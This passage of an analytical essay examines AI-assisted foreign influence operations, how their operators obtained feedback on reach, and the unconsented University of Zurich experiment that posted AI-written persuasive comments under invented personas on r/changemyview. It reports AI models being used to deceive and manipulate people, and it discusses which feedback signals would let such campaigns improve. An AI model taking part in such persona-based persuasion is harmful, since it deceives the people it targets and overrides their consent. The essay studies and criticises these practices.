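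The press coverage confirms the event and the politician's response. It gives weaker support to the operators' account of how they caused them, but matches that account closely enough to make it plausible. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". A superior would have overestimated the operation by believing every report, or missed a real success by dismissing them all.

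Dark Clark also drew responses from a government and a fact-checking outlet. During protests in Bolivia in May, it released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In Ecuador, the fact-checking outlet Lupa Media reported on a TikTok video that falsely claimed the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine.

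A government denial is much harder to fake than a like. It suggests that officials thought the story had spread or soon would, but they may have acted before many people heard it, and they do not report how many believed it. The denial may be enough for a campaign meant to cause alarm, but a campaign meant to make Bolivians think worse of their government would still have to find out whether their opinions had changed.

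The response in Poland is harder to interpret. If the Peruvian events were meant to change opinion in Latin America, a Polish politician's reaction contaminates the feedback, even though he is real and unpaid. If they were meant to harm Ukraine anywhere, his reaction was a success. The operators could have chosen the second interpretation after they saw the news.

| Operation | What is known about the response | OpenAI's rating |
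|---|---|---|
| Fish Food | 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch; no pickup by mainstream outlets found | Top end of Category Three |
| No Bell | Little impact on social media; 53 articles under one invented name | Low end of Category Four |
| Bogus Bylines | Almost 100 articles, often with little reaction | Category Four for the articles, Category Two for the comments |
| Dark Clark | Press stories, fact-checks, official denials and a response from a Polish politician | Category Five |

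Bot Mutiny and Johnson both give Dark Clark's rating as Category Five, the highest OpenAI has given to an operation it disrupted. Johnson also calls the two October cases the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI has reported. That is true only if "high-impact" means Category Five, since No Bell and Trolling Stone had both reached the low end of Category Four in February through press placements.

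OpenAI says press placements tend to outperform fake accounts across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years. That is plausible, but the Breakout Scale exaggerates the advantage, because an operation with an article in the mainstream press usually ranks above one without, however few people read the article. Fish Food's most-seen tweet may well have reached more people than a column in a small Florida newspaper.

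A convincing front does not guarantee reach either. The International Burke Institute had research papers, a "sovereignty index" and a list of experts that included at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations staff members, none of whom had heard of it. Its audience was still modest, and Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, considers the infrastructure more notable than the audience. Much of the academic work on the institute's website appears to be copied, whereas Dark Clark's center seems to have published mostly original work by its unwitting staff. The original work may have helped Dark Clark, but two cases are too few to tell.

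### A forum where people report changing their minds

None of these operations had a direct measure of persuasion. The Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has several million members, has something close to one. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their view, they can award it a "delta" and explain why.

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on the forum between November 2024 and March 2025. Without telling the forum's users, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments, which received more than 100 deltas. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three approaches. In the first, a model saw only the post it was answering. In the second, it also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from their past activity. The third used a model the researchers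 had trained on earlier comments that won deltas.

The first approach succeeded in about 17% of cases, the second in 18% and the third in 9%, compared with about 3% for human commenters. Some of those people presumably put less effort into their comments than they could have, so the comparison doesn't show that a model beats a person who is trying hard.

Rates this high would be extremely useful to a learning campaign. By the usual textbook standard, telling 17% from 9% takes about 270 attempts per version, while comparing the farmer's and the student's posts takes 11,700 views. A delta is also more direct evidence of persuasion than a view, because the person has said they changed their mind. But telling 18% from 17% would still take about 23,000 attempts per version, so the experiment can't show that personal information made the comments more persuasive.

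The weak result of the third approach suggests that training on a good signal doesn't always help. Those deltas had rewarded arguments written by people, and a model that learned to imitate those arguments may have lost some of what made its own effective. A campaign that learned from deltas on its own comments might do better, but the researchers didn't test that.

Deltas are also an imperfect measure of persuasion. People on r/changemyview have asked others to challenge their views, unlike most people scrolling through a feed. A delta can reward a small concession, and it does not show whether the person still holds the new view a month later. An automated account could also post an opinion and award deltas, although its operator would have less reason to do this than to sell likes. The experiment is strong evidence that AI-written arguments can persuade willing participants, but much weaker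 evidence that a campaign could persuade voters who never asked for a debate.

The experiment caused an outcry when the forum's moderators made it public in April 2025. Nobody had consented to take part, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The accounts' personas included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The moderators objected that people came to the forum to talk to other people, and that the researchers had manipulated users on sensitive subjects and profiled them without permission. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

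The researchers replied that they had reviewed every comment before posting it, and that society needed to know how persuasive such systems were under realistic conditions. The second point has some merit, since people who know they are talking to a bot may respond differently. But it does not justify inventing a rape survivor, because the researchers could have tested AI-written arguments without doing so. They decided not to publish the paper. Influence operations don't answer to an ethics committee, so they could collect this kind of data even though researchers who respect consent can't.

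### Better signals or more reach

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect AI swarms to improve themselves once they have "sufficient signals", and these cases suggest that operations can get such signals. The service that used Claude found tens of thousands of real accounts to talk to. The Zurich experiment obtained a direct report of changed views. AI can also help operators get into better channels. Linvill told NPR that it gave the Iranian authors language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar operation would have found much harder a few years earlier. If one campaign combined these advantages, the fake replies that would have misled Sneer Review might hardly affect it.

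DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns influence public opinion. Her opening examples, such as Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, concern production. The numbers from the operations in the table don't settle the question either, because views, published articles and official denials don't measure belief. Even in IO Factory's simulations, engagement and effect were separate quantities.

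The two positions are compatible because Schroeder and colleagues describe what a campaign could do with good feedback, while DiResta asks what campaigns have achieved. The operations documented so far better support her doubt. Those that reached real people got either little reaction from readers or reactions that were hard to interpret, and none is known to have used audience responses to improve its messages. OpenAI wrote that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines closely resembled complex operations from before AI, except that AI made some of the work easier.

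But hardly anyone has measured whether these operations persuaded people, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that they failed to. Relying on bad data as a lasting defence would also be unwise, because the Zurich researchers needed only a few months and a suitable forum to get far better feedback than any of these operations is known to have had.

A campaign like Storm-1516, whose main aim is attention, could also operate without evidence that it persuades people. Jackson and Hendrix explain that the Clemson researchers followed the campaign's false stories from social media into Google searches. People may search for a story to check whether it is false, so a rise in searches is a poor measure of belief but a much better measure of attention.
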